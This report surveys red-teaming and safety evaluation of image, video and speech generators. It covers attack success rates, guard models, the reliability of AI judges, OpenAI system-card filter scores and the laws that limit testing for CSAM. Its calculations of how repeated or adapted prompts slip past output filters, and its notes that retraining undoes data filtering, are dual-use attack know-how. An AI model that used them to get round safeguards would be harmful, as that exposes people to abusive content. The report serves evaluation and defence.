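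The researchers tested four generators, and three experts watched every video. An attack counted as successful only if at least two experts agreed that the video showed the intended harm. The open models LTX-2, daVinci-MagiHuman and MiniMax-H3 produced such videos for 91.7%, 78.8% and 73.2% of requests, respectively. LTX-2 received all 11,024 requests, while the other two received fewer because the researchers did not test them with every combination of inputs.

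Seedance 2.0, a commercial service tested with its own safeguards, produced a video showing the intended harm for 34.0% of requests. It returned no video for 3,804 requests, which the researchers counted as refusals. Of the 7,220 videos it produced, 3,750 (52%) showed the intended harm.

Seedance's failure rate varied widely between combinations of inputs. It was 65.9% for requests that combined text, audio and video but only 5.5% for those that combined an image, audio and video. Jiang and colleagues attribute such differences to "model-specific weaknesses" and don't explain this one further. The mix of attack styles accounts for very little of the difference. If each style had succeeded at its average rate, the two combinations would have differed by only about one percentage point.

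In their counts, Seedance failed on at least 36% of requests in every combination that included text and on at most 21% in every combination that did not. Pooling the requests gives rates of 44.9% with text and 17.2% without it. LTX-2 failed less often with text (88.5%) than without it (96.5%), so written text does not always make an attack more effective.

Seedance's filters may be stricter with pictures and recordings than with words, or the model may have trouble creating the intended scene without written directions. The first would be a success for the safeguards, while the second would be a limitation that a better model might overcome. The published results don't show which explanation is right because they count refusals and failed scenes together for each combination.

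Seedance also failed on 24.3% of requests made entirely of harmless parts when they had two inputs, 44.5% when they had three and 74.0% when they had four, though the last figure comes from only 50 requests. A more controlled experiment gave a less clear picture of whether more inputs make a system less safe. The researchers took 100 openly harmful requests, kept the harmful part the same and added one, two or three harmless inputs. Seedance failed on 30 requests with one added input, 28 with two and 36 with three.

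### What guard models catch

Blocking a request before the generator runs would prevent the harm whatever the generator's weaknesses, so Jiang and colleagues also gave the requests to guard models. Only two of the eight existing models they tested could accept all four types of input. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, caught 61.4% of the harmful requests, and GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard model, caught 71.5%. The other six caught between 9.7% and 59.6%, partly because they couldn't read some of the inputs.

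GuardReasoner-Omni caught 86% of openly harmful requests but only about half of those with a disguised aim. The guards also missed more harmful content when more harmless material came with it. In the experiment with 100 harmful parts, GuardReasoner-Omni's recall fell from 73% with one harmless input to 56% with three, and Qwen3-Omni's fell from 79% to 60%.

The researchers then trained their own guard, PerceptGuard, partly on examples with safety labels for each input and for the whole combination. It caught 86.1% of the benchmark's requests. The training data excluded the benchmark's scenarios but included examples of several of its attack methods, so the guard's recall could be lower against methods it wasn't trained on.

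PerceptGuard also produced fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 10.2% for Qwen3-Omni and 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. Most of these requests were probably easy to recognise as safe, because the researchers had made them by removing the harmful parts of existing requests. On 428 harder pairs of pictures and text, which look suspicious but are harmless in context, PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 42.5% and the other two about 65%. A company that used any of these guards to block requests automatically would block many harmless requests that look suspicious.

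### How reliable are AI judges?

Most of the figures above depend on an AI model's rating of whether an output is harmful. Lee and colleagues checked their three AI judges against three people, who rated a subset of the outputs on the same four-point scale. The correlation between the average AI rating and the average human rating was 0.962, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This is strong evidence that the judges put outputs in roughly the right order of severity, but weaker evidence that the failure rates are correct. A judge that rated every output one point too low would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

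Another concern is that all three judges came from the same families as models in the test. Rauh and colleagues had warned that related models may share blind spots. The tested models were also poor judges of their own work. Most agreed with the outside judges on only about 60% of their own outputs, compared with about half for random guessing.

Peng and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human labels. The two matched for 94.4% of outputs when the judge was given the intent of the request and for 93.7% when it was given only the output. For edited images without the intent, agreement fell to 79.9%. An edit that makes someone look slightly injured, for instance, may be hard to notice without knowing what the user asked for.

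When the researchers had a much larger model from the same family judge the same outputs, the share rated harmful in light of the request rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. That rise of about eight points is larger than many of the differences between models that benchmarks report.

The largest discrepancy between people and AI judges is in video with sound. Jiang and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate the 32,592 videos that their experts had watched. The experts were unanimous on 96.26% of them, and the AI judges on 62.29%. The AI judges also missed a great deal of harm. The table shows the share of generated videos that a majority of each group rated harmful, so it leaves out requests that Seedance refused.

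| Generator | Videos | Experts | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 11,024 | 91.7% | 54.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 5,024 | 78.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 9,324 | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 7,220 | 51.9% | 40.1% |
| All | 32,592 | 75.6% | 49.0% |

Relying on the AI judges would have produced almost identical rates for LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman, which the experts put 13 points apart. It would also have made the open models look much closer to Seedance than they were. When the researchers inspected the errors, they found that the judges had missed harm that depended on picture and sound together, as well as harmful words and symbols within frames.

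The experts are also an imperfect standard. They had trained together on the same definitions, which helps explain why they agreed so often, and they knew what each attack was aiming for, which makes subtle harm easier to see. But they counted an attack as successful only if the video was harmful in the way the attack intended, so a looser definition is unlikely to explain why they found more harm.

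AI judges can also overcount. In the study of Grok on X, the AI judge flagged far more conversations as abuse than the human reviewer confirmed. A research team therefore has to compare the judge with human reviewers on a sample of each kind of output it tests, because adding a standard margin can't correct for errors that run in both directions.

### Generated speech

Evidence about generated speech is even thinner. Much audio safety research concerns recordings a model receives. For example, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes a test that presents each unsafe request as both text and speech, then compares the model's answers when it has understood both.

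*Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) tests speech output from five systems that read text aloud. The two conventional text-to-speech systems voiced the harmful text without any sign of a safeguard. The other three, which used language models that process audio, generally refused. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused to voice more than 80% of the harmful text in one dataset, although refusal rates varied between models and datasets.

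The researchers measured harm by running a toxicity detector on a transcript of the speech, so they could not detect harm conveyed only by the voice.

Other sounds have received some attention. *TTA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that generate audio from a written description, includes a test for toxic sound, which it defines as sound that expresses aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, even without explicit language. This definition covers a scream or a menacing tone, which a transcript would omit, but not a pleasant recording that impersonates someone.

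The experts who rated videos for Jiang and colleagues listened to the speech and other sounds but gave each video a single overall verdict, so their 32,592 verdicts do not provide a separate failure rate for audio. The benchmark's five categories of harm are violence, sexual content, illegal activity, hate and politically sensitive content. It has no category for imitating a private person's voice without permission.

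## What do developers test before release, and what do their scores mean?

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is a useful example because Sora 2 generated video with synchronised sound and OpenAI explained how it turned human testers' attacks into scores.

### From attacks to scores

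OpenAI's own red teamers looked for new risks, and outside members of its Red Team Network attacked the model and its safeguards. The outside testers tried to produce sexual content, nudity, extremism, self-harm, violence and gore, political persuasion and material that helps with wrongdoing. They also examined youth safety and the use of real people's likenesses, uploaded forbidden material and tried jailbreaks. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, its lists of blocked terms and the thresholds at which its filters block content.

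The company also collected thousands of adversarial prompts from targeted red teaming and sorted them by use and policy area. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which was meant to comply even when the released model would refuse. Without that version, many prompts would have produced no video for the output filters to check. OpenAI graded the resulting videos and turned them into an automated test of its safety stack. The stack scanned video frames, captions and audio transcripts. For each category, the test measured the share of unsafe videos that the stack blocked (its recall) and the share of harmless videos that it let through.

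| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content or nudity (adults), using a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content or nudity (adults), no likeness used | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

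OpenAI reports these scores to two decimal places, which may be more precision than the test supports. It did not publish the number of videos in each category. If a category contained 500 unsafe videos, a score of 96% would have a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, at least as large as the difference between the scores for violence and for sexual content without a likeness.

The table has no row for minors, fraud, impersonation by voice or wrongdoing, although the red team tested wrongdoing. It covers real people's likenesses only in sexual content. OpenAI had other protections in some of these areas. At launch, for example, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people who had not opted in. But the table doesn't show how well those protections worked.

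The omission of voice impersonation is especially serious because the stack checked sound by scanning a transcript, which doesn't show whose voice it is. OpenAI acknowledged more broadly that some deceptive content is "not easily detectable by classifiers", the models that sort content into allowed and forbidden, and said it also relied on provenance tools to reduce that risk.

### What a recall of 96.04% means

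For sexual content without a likeness, a recall of 96.04% means the filters missed 3.96% of the unsafe videos. At that rate, they would miss 39,600 of a million such videos. For self-harm, where recall was 99.70%, they would miss 3,000 of a million unsafe videos.

A person whose first attempt fails can also try again. If every try produces an unsafe video, and the filters have the same chance of missing each one whatever happened before, the probability of at least one success in 20 tries is

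1 − 0.9604²⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%.

The real figures could be lower because the test left out several obstacles. OpenAI labelled both scores "at output", which suggests that they exclude the effect of prompt filters, which stop some requests earlier. The released model might also have refused or made something milder. If it produced the forbidden video in a quarter of attempts, 9,900 videos per million attempts would get through, and the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would fall to about 18%. A company can also suspend someone who keeps trying.

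Repeated tries are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the filters always miss the videos from 3.96% of prompts and always catch the rest. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 20 times would still have only a 3.96% chance of success, because a prompt that is blocked once will be blocked every time. Real filters probably fall between this extreme and full independence. The 55% figure is therefore an upper limit on the average success rate for people who simply repeat a prompt, provided the 3.96% miss rate is right.

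That limit doesn't apply to people who change their prompts after each failure. They learn which wordings work and share them, so their success rate can rise with practice. The miss rate may also be an underestimate. OpenAI used red-team findings to tune the filters and red-team prompts to test them. If the same attacks served both purposes, the filters would probably do better on the test than against attacks the company hadn't seen.

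The scores for harmless videos also need careful interpretation. Suppose that one in every 1,000 videos is unsafe and that the scores for sexual content without a likeness apply to all videos. Out of a million videos, the filters would block about 960 unsafe ones and 38,000 harmless ones, so nearly 98% of the blocked videos would be harmless. The share is probably much smaller in practice, because the harmless videos in the test also seem to have come from adversarial prompts and would have looked more like forbidden material than a typical harmless video does.

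### Two ways to score the same system

Recall alone doesn't show how many attempts succeed, because that also depends on how often the generator makes something unsafe. Sora 2's table gives only recall, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives both recall and the rate of unsafe output, for a standard mode and for a "thinking" mode that reasons about the request and can use tools before making a picture. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Thinking mode produced so few unsafe pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

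| Measure | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe images caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe images caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Attempts with a safe outcome | 99.1% | 99.2% |

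The filters missed 3.9% of unsafe images in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode, yet the two modes were almost equally safe overall. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe images, so the filters had fewer unsafe ones to catch. Those that remained may have been harder to recognise. If a developer published only the filters' recall, the share of unsafe images they caught, thinking mode would look about three times as unsafe as standard mode.

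Sora 2's 96.04% therefore measures the same kind of thing as the 96.1% in this table. The 99.1% measures something different, so the gap between it and Sora 2's figure does not show that the image system leaked far less.

The recall figures also depend on the grader, because OpenAI counted only the unsafe images that the grader recognised. If the grader had missed a tenth of the truly unsafe images in standard mode, and the filters had missed the same ones, the number of unsafe images would have been about 761 instead of 685, and the true recall would have been 86%. The grader and the main filter are both AI models that reason about content policies, so they probably miss some of the same images, though the card contains no evidence of how many.

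### Averages that hide weak categories

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI broke down the results by policy area. The table below gives the results for Sunburst, the model whose overall rate of unsafe images shown was 1.09%. The last column gives approximate recall, which is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and shown shares.

| Policy area | Safe image | Unsafe image blocked | Unsafe image shown | Approximate recall |
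|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

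Sexual prompts nearly always made the generator produce forbidden content, but the safety stack blocked almost all of it. When prompts concerned wrongdoing, the generator usually made a safe picture, but the stack missed about a fifth of the unsafe ones. This may be because nudity is visible in a picture, whereas a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram or document.

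These estimates are rough because some categories are small. The published percentages are consistent with a wrongdoing category of 245 prompts, in which 32 led to unsafe images and 7 of those got through. The true recall could plausibly be from about 61% to 89%. The perfect score for extremism is even less informative, because its percentages are consistent with only 39 prompts. A system that failed 7% of the time would still have a reasonable chance of passing all 39.

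OpenAI also ran Images 2.0 on this test, and 1.64% of its attempts ended with an unsafe image shown. Sunburst, the newer model, did slightly better on the same prompts, at 1.09%, but this could be due to chance, since none of the differences in the share of unsafe images shown was statistically significant. In the April test, the figure for Images 2.0 in standard mode was 0.87%, which would make Sunburst look worse, but the prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed between the tests.

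The current version, Images 2.6, came out on 4 November 2026. It has its own card in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* collection, covering safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. Two of its new features affect how to test it. It can now make animated GIFs, so testers need to consider the order of frames as well as single pictures. It is also faster, and OpenAI reports that developers can get a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. At that speed, 20 tries in a row take about two minutes. If the tries were independent and each had a 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe image, Sunburst's rate on the adversarial test, the chance of getting at least one would be about 20%.

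### Scores for voice

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two models that listen and speak at the same time. They replaced the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI tested them with recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, and with synthetic speech made from prompts it wrote to cover difficult cases.

On the real recordings, the larger model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor. It also scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.96 for both personal data and self-harm, and 0.90 for mental health. It scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, which concerns users who come to depend on the assistant. Its predecessor scored 0.88, but OpenAI found that the fall was not statistically significant.

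The improvement over the older models is probably larger on this test than it would be in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases in which those models had not given ideal answers. A new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would appear safer, because the test was not built around its failures.

GPT-Live-1 did better on emotional reliance in the synthetic test, scoring 0.91. In the same test, it scored 1.00 for hate and 0.97 for gore. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing towards unsafe answers.

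Both tests measure whether the assistant answers a spoken request safely, but they don't measure harm done by the voice itself. Internal and external red teamers did examine impersonation, scams, child-like voices and attempts to make the model identify a speaker. They began before OpenAI had given the model any safety training and carried out two more rounds as OpenAI added protections. OpenAI reports that the models already followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation at the start, but it gives no number of attempts or failures, so readers can't tell how thoroughly this was tested.

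### How instructions shape what testers find

The harms that testers find depend partly on their instructions. These range from a single sentence asking for bad behaviour to several hundred words of definitions, examples and rules. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, catalogued this variety in 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and then measured its effect.

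They began with instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They described each harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison. This gave 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3). An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open-weight language models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker, its method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

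More detailed instructions did not consistently raise or lower attack success. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the narrowest. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% with the narrowest. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the narrowest 5.3%. The researchers think that naming a severe harm triggered refusals, which vaguer attacks avoided.

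Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%), and medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. This part of the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing five existing templates, which also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

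Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. But choosing a different harm changes the task as well as the wording, and some harms are easier to elicit. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for their argument about what an exercise covers than for a claim about phrasing.

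They also argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. This is more persuasive for comparisons between companies. It goes too far for a developer that runs the same attacks on each new version of a model, because the developer can still see whether the rate has changed. The attackers and targets in the experiment were language models, so the effects may differ in size for human testers and for media generators. The main findings held when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as the attacker or the target.

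In a test like Sora 2's, the instructions given to red teamers can affect every later run. OpenAI built the automated evaluation from prompts that red teamers had produced, so any harm they neglected would be tested with few prompts each time. The company listed the areas its testers covered but did not publish their instructions.

### Harms without a published score

None of these four OpenAI cards gives a separate score for fraud, impersonation or content involving minors, though broader categories may include some of this material. In the Images 2.5 results, for example, the "other" category combines fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, so its 94% recall doesn't separately measure how well the system protects a person's likeness.

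In other cases OpenAI describes a test but not its result. A bioweapons expert who reviewed pictures from Images 2.0 judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI then tested its filter on 772 pictures of this type and reported recall and precision (the share of blocked items that should have been blocked) comparable to those of its text filters, but gave neither number. For Images 2.5, OpenAI asked the models to answer questions about biology and cybersecurity by drawing their reasoning and final answer in a picture, and then graded the answer. Neither model reached the company's threshold for high risk, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

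Outside tests give some figures for other companies' generators, but the figures aren't comparable. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, produced safe outputs 52% and 40% of the time. The prompts differ from OpenAI's, so these figures do not show that either system is less safe than ChatGPT Images. The study of xAI's Grok on X leaves out the requests that Grok's safeguards stopped, so it can't give a recall figure.

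Although the scores for minors are missing, OpenAI says that it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors in its image products. In November 2026 it also released a filter for recognising CSAM. The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes offline and online evaluations, results for different demographic groups and a list of known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move. Platforms have had only a few such tools for finding previously unidentified abuse images, and their makers have disclosed little about how well they work.

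Those evaluations measure how well a filter recognises abuse images, not how often a generator can be made to produce new ones. A red team could measure that directly only by trying to create such images.

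## What are testers forbidden to test?

A red team can test whether a chatbot will write a phishing email by asking for one, but testing an image generator for child sexual abuse material in the same way could be a crime, because a successful attack would produce an image that is illegal to make or possess. In November 2025, the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* described companies as "legally blocked" from such tests, or at significant legal risk if they ran them. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

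In the UK, a tester could also break the law by getting a chatbot to produce advice on how to sexually abuse children, because possessing such advice in writing is an offence.

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn set out who may do what, mainly under US law. In their table, hotlines are bodies that receive reports of abuse images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a computer recognise a known file without storing the picture.

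| Activity | Public | AI developers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Only law enforcement is allowed to do what a full red-team test would require, but Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical skill.

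### Intimate images and extreme pornography

The ban is less complete for intimate images of adults, because it depends on consent. In February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force new offences of creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. A tester can avoid committing these offences by using photographs of adults who have agreed, or pictures of invented people.

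Volunteers work well for testing whether a system will undress someone in an uploaded photo. They are less useful for testing protections for celebrities, since a filter that recognises famous faces may not react to an unknown one. Tests for CSAM have no equivalent of a volunteer, and UK law also covers realistic images of children who don't exist.

Extreme pornography is closer to CSAM in this respect. Possessing it is an offence in the UK, and the offence can apply to a realistic image of people who never existed.

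The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives developers a further reason to test whether their tools can produce intimate images. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use. A developer has a defence if it can prove it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone without consent. Test results would be useful evidence of those steps.

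### The UK's testing defence

The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of tools for generating child abuse images. On 12 November 2025, the government proposed a broader replacement. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*, that the new power would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

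Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for creating illegal images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. He promised strict safeguards for testers the government authorised.

Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but section 111 protects no one until the Secretary of State uses it to make regulations that create the defence and Parliament approves them. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers without a further vote. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

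An authorised person could test whether a technology was built to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The defence could cover making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images. Covering the sharing of images matters because a tester may need to send an output to a colleague.

The list of offences omits the new offence of making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images. A tester who adapted a model to test whether it could become such a tool would need a different defence, unless the Secretary of State used the power to extend the list.

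The testing provisions in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June, two months after the Act passed, but they only create a power to make regulations. No regulations or authorised testers appear to have been announced by early December 2026. Without them, a British developer has no more protection than it had before the Act.

The Act also creates an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. It was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. Existing law bans the images but not the models optimised to produce them. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

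Once in force, the offence could affect testers who retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive, because if the safeguards fail, the testers might be left with an illegal generator. The testing defence could protect them. The offence also has its own defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company might argue that routine product testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged.

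### Permission without a duty

Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the proposal but argued that testing should be mandatory. Under the Act, a company that expects embarrassing results can choose not to apply for authorisation.

In December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to require independent testing of advanced AI models in general. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

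That is a serious concern about a broad testing regime for every advanced model. It is less persuasive against a narrow duty to test whether image generators can make CSAM, an ability few legitimate companies would defend. But the government would have to make the tests lawful before it could reasonably require them, so the missing regulations are the more immediate problem.

### The United States and the EU

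US federal law does not ban every synthetic image of child sexual abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. Congress then passed a narrower law, section 1466A, which covers computer-generated images if they meet the legal standard for obscenity (Traverse Legal, *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*). Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

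This distinction gives testers little protection in practice. The same prompt might produce an invented child on one try and a recognisable real one on the next, and nobody can judge whether a picture is obscene until the model has generated it.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no federal law protected companies or researchers who tested for CSAM. Kale and colleagues described the same obstacle in July 2026. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but this exemption does not prevent federal prosecution.

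Pfefferkorn, who works at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour, a legal guarantee that good-faith testers will not be prosecuted. The Department of Justice could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute them, though a later administration could withdraw that promise. The department adopted a similar policy for good-faith computer security researchers in 2022.

Offenders might pose as testers to claim the exemption. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. This would make the exemption harder to abuse but would exclude independent researchers unless the company hired them.

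Newser reports that she repeated her call for a safe harbour after Grok's sexualised images became a scandal in early 2026. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports her position on the law but expresses doubt that xAI, Grok's developer, is very interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour would help only the companies that want to test, and the NSPCC has the same concern about the British scheme.

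Several bills in Congress address related problems:

- A bill from Senators Cornyn and Kim deals with CSAM in training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*.
- The SAFE AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. It would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to produce benchmarks and tests, as PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Unless someone could lawfully create the images, those tests would have to use substitutes. AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) records its introduction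 in the Senate on 21 July 2026.
- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of certain organisations that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to the Senate text published by Congress.wiki (2026). It is a precedent for a narrow exemption, but it concerns the storage of evidence.

In the EU, the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images as well as photographs. It leaves member states some room to allow defences for scientific work, so whether a tester has a defence depends on national law.

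### Testing the parts separately

Because developers can't test for CSAM directly, some test proxies, which are lawful stand-ins for the forbidden content. Kale and colleagues report that others avoid such testing entirely. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends choosing proxies with advice from lawyers and child-safety specialists. It also recommends testing several languages, different media and requests spread over many steps.

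One approach is to check separately whether a generator can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults. Thorn believes a model with both abilities can combine them. Kale and colleagues showed that image models can combine harmless features in this way. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still generate blonde people in glasses.

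A model may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none, by combining concepts it learned separately. But testing those concepts separately cannot show whether a product's filters would stop the combination.

Filters that work on some combinations of concepts can fail on others. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) trained detectors on examples of safe concepts that become harmful when combined, then tested them on unfamiliar pairs. The recall of one of the more stable detectors fell from 84.87% to 69.89%. A developer that measures a filter's recall on lawful combinations therefore cannot assume the same recall for CSAM.

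### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to remove a capability by filtering a model's training images. Removing known CSAM is not enough if the model can still generate such material by combining other concepts, so child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this recommendation with a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in image datasets. The best method found 94%, so it would miss 6 million pictures in a dataset with 100 million pictures of children.

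The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. They define a model as secure against a particular attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max.

Here t₁ is the time it takes to modify the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of tries before success becomes likely. The developer chooses t_max, which is how long the model should resist the attacker, such as 20 years.

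Someone who only writes prompts does not modify the model, so t₁ is zero. If each try takes ten seconds, Q must be about 63 million for the model to resist that person for 20 years. In the experiment, Q was at most 12 after filtering, which would take two minutes. Filtering had some effect, since the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

People able to retrain the model could undo the protection from filtering, even when the filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at generating harmless pictures, such as those of playgrounds.

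The figure of 12 tries applies to glasses, not to CSAM. Combining children with sexual content may be easier or harder for a model, and the researchers could not lawfully check. The models were also based on Stable Diffusion 1, an older design. The study is strong evidence that filtering can leave a concept easy to generate, but it doesn't measure the success rate of a real attack.

An earlier research model had no pictures of people in its training data, and its developers could not prompt it to produce any. Few users would want an image generator with that limitation.

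### Classifiers and the people who check them

Hashes identify copies of known abuse images. Developers need classifiers to find new ones, and to build those they usually need help from organisations that are allowed to hold the material. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that when a model performs badly, they have to wait for these organisations to review the results, which slows their work.

OpenAI has a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. A developer can measure such a classifier's recall, the share of abuse images it catches, if a partner has suitable examples. But running it on a generator's output does not show how many abuse images the classifier missed. If it flags fewer images after the generator is updated, the generator may have become safer, or the classifier may be worse at recognising the new images. Kale and colleagues identify the shortage of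 realistic examples as an unsolved problem for detection.

Even lawful tests can produce illegal images by accident. The Tech Coalition advises companies to plan for this and notes that they must report such images to NCMEC or the relevant authority. It has written a template for reports of images produced in tests, so that police do not treat these reports like those with an ordinary suspect or victim.

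The group also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they find. For example, 500 harmful outputs would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. The group's members have an obvious interest in this advice, but the arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason for companies to publish the number of attempts alongside the failures.

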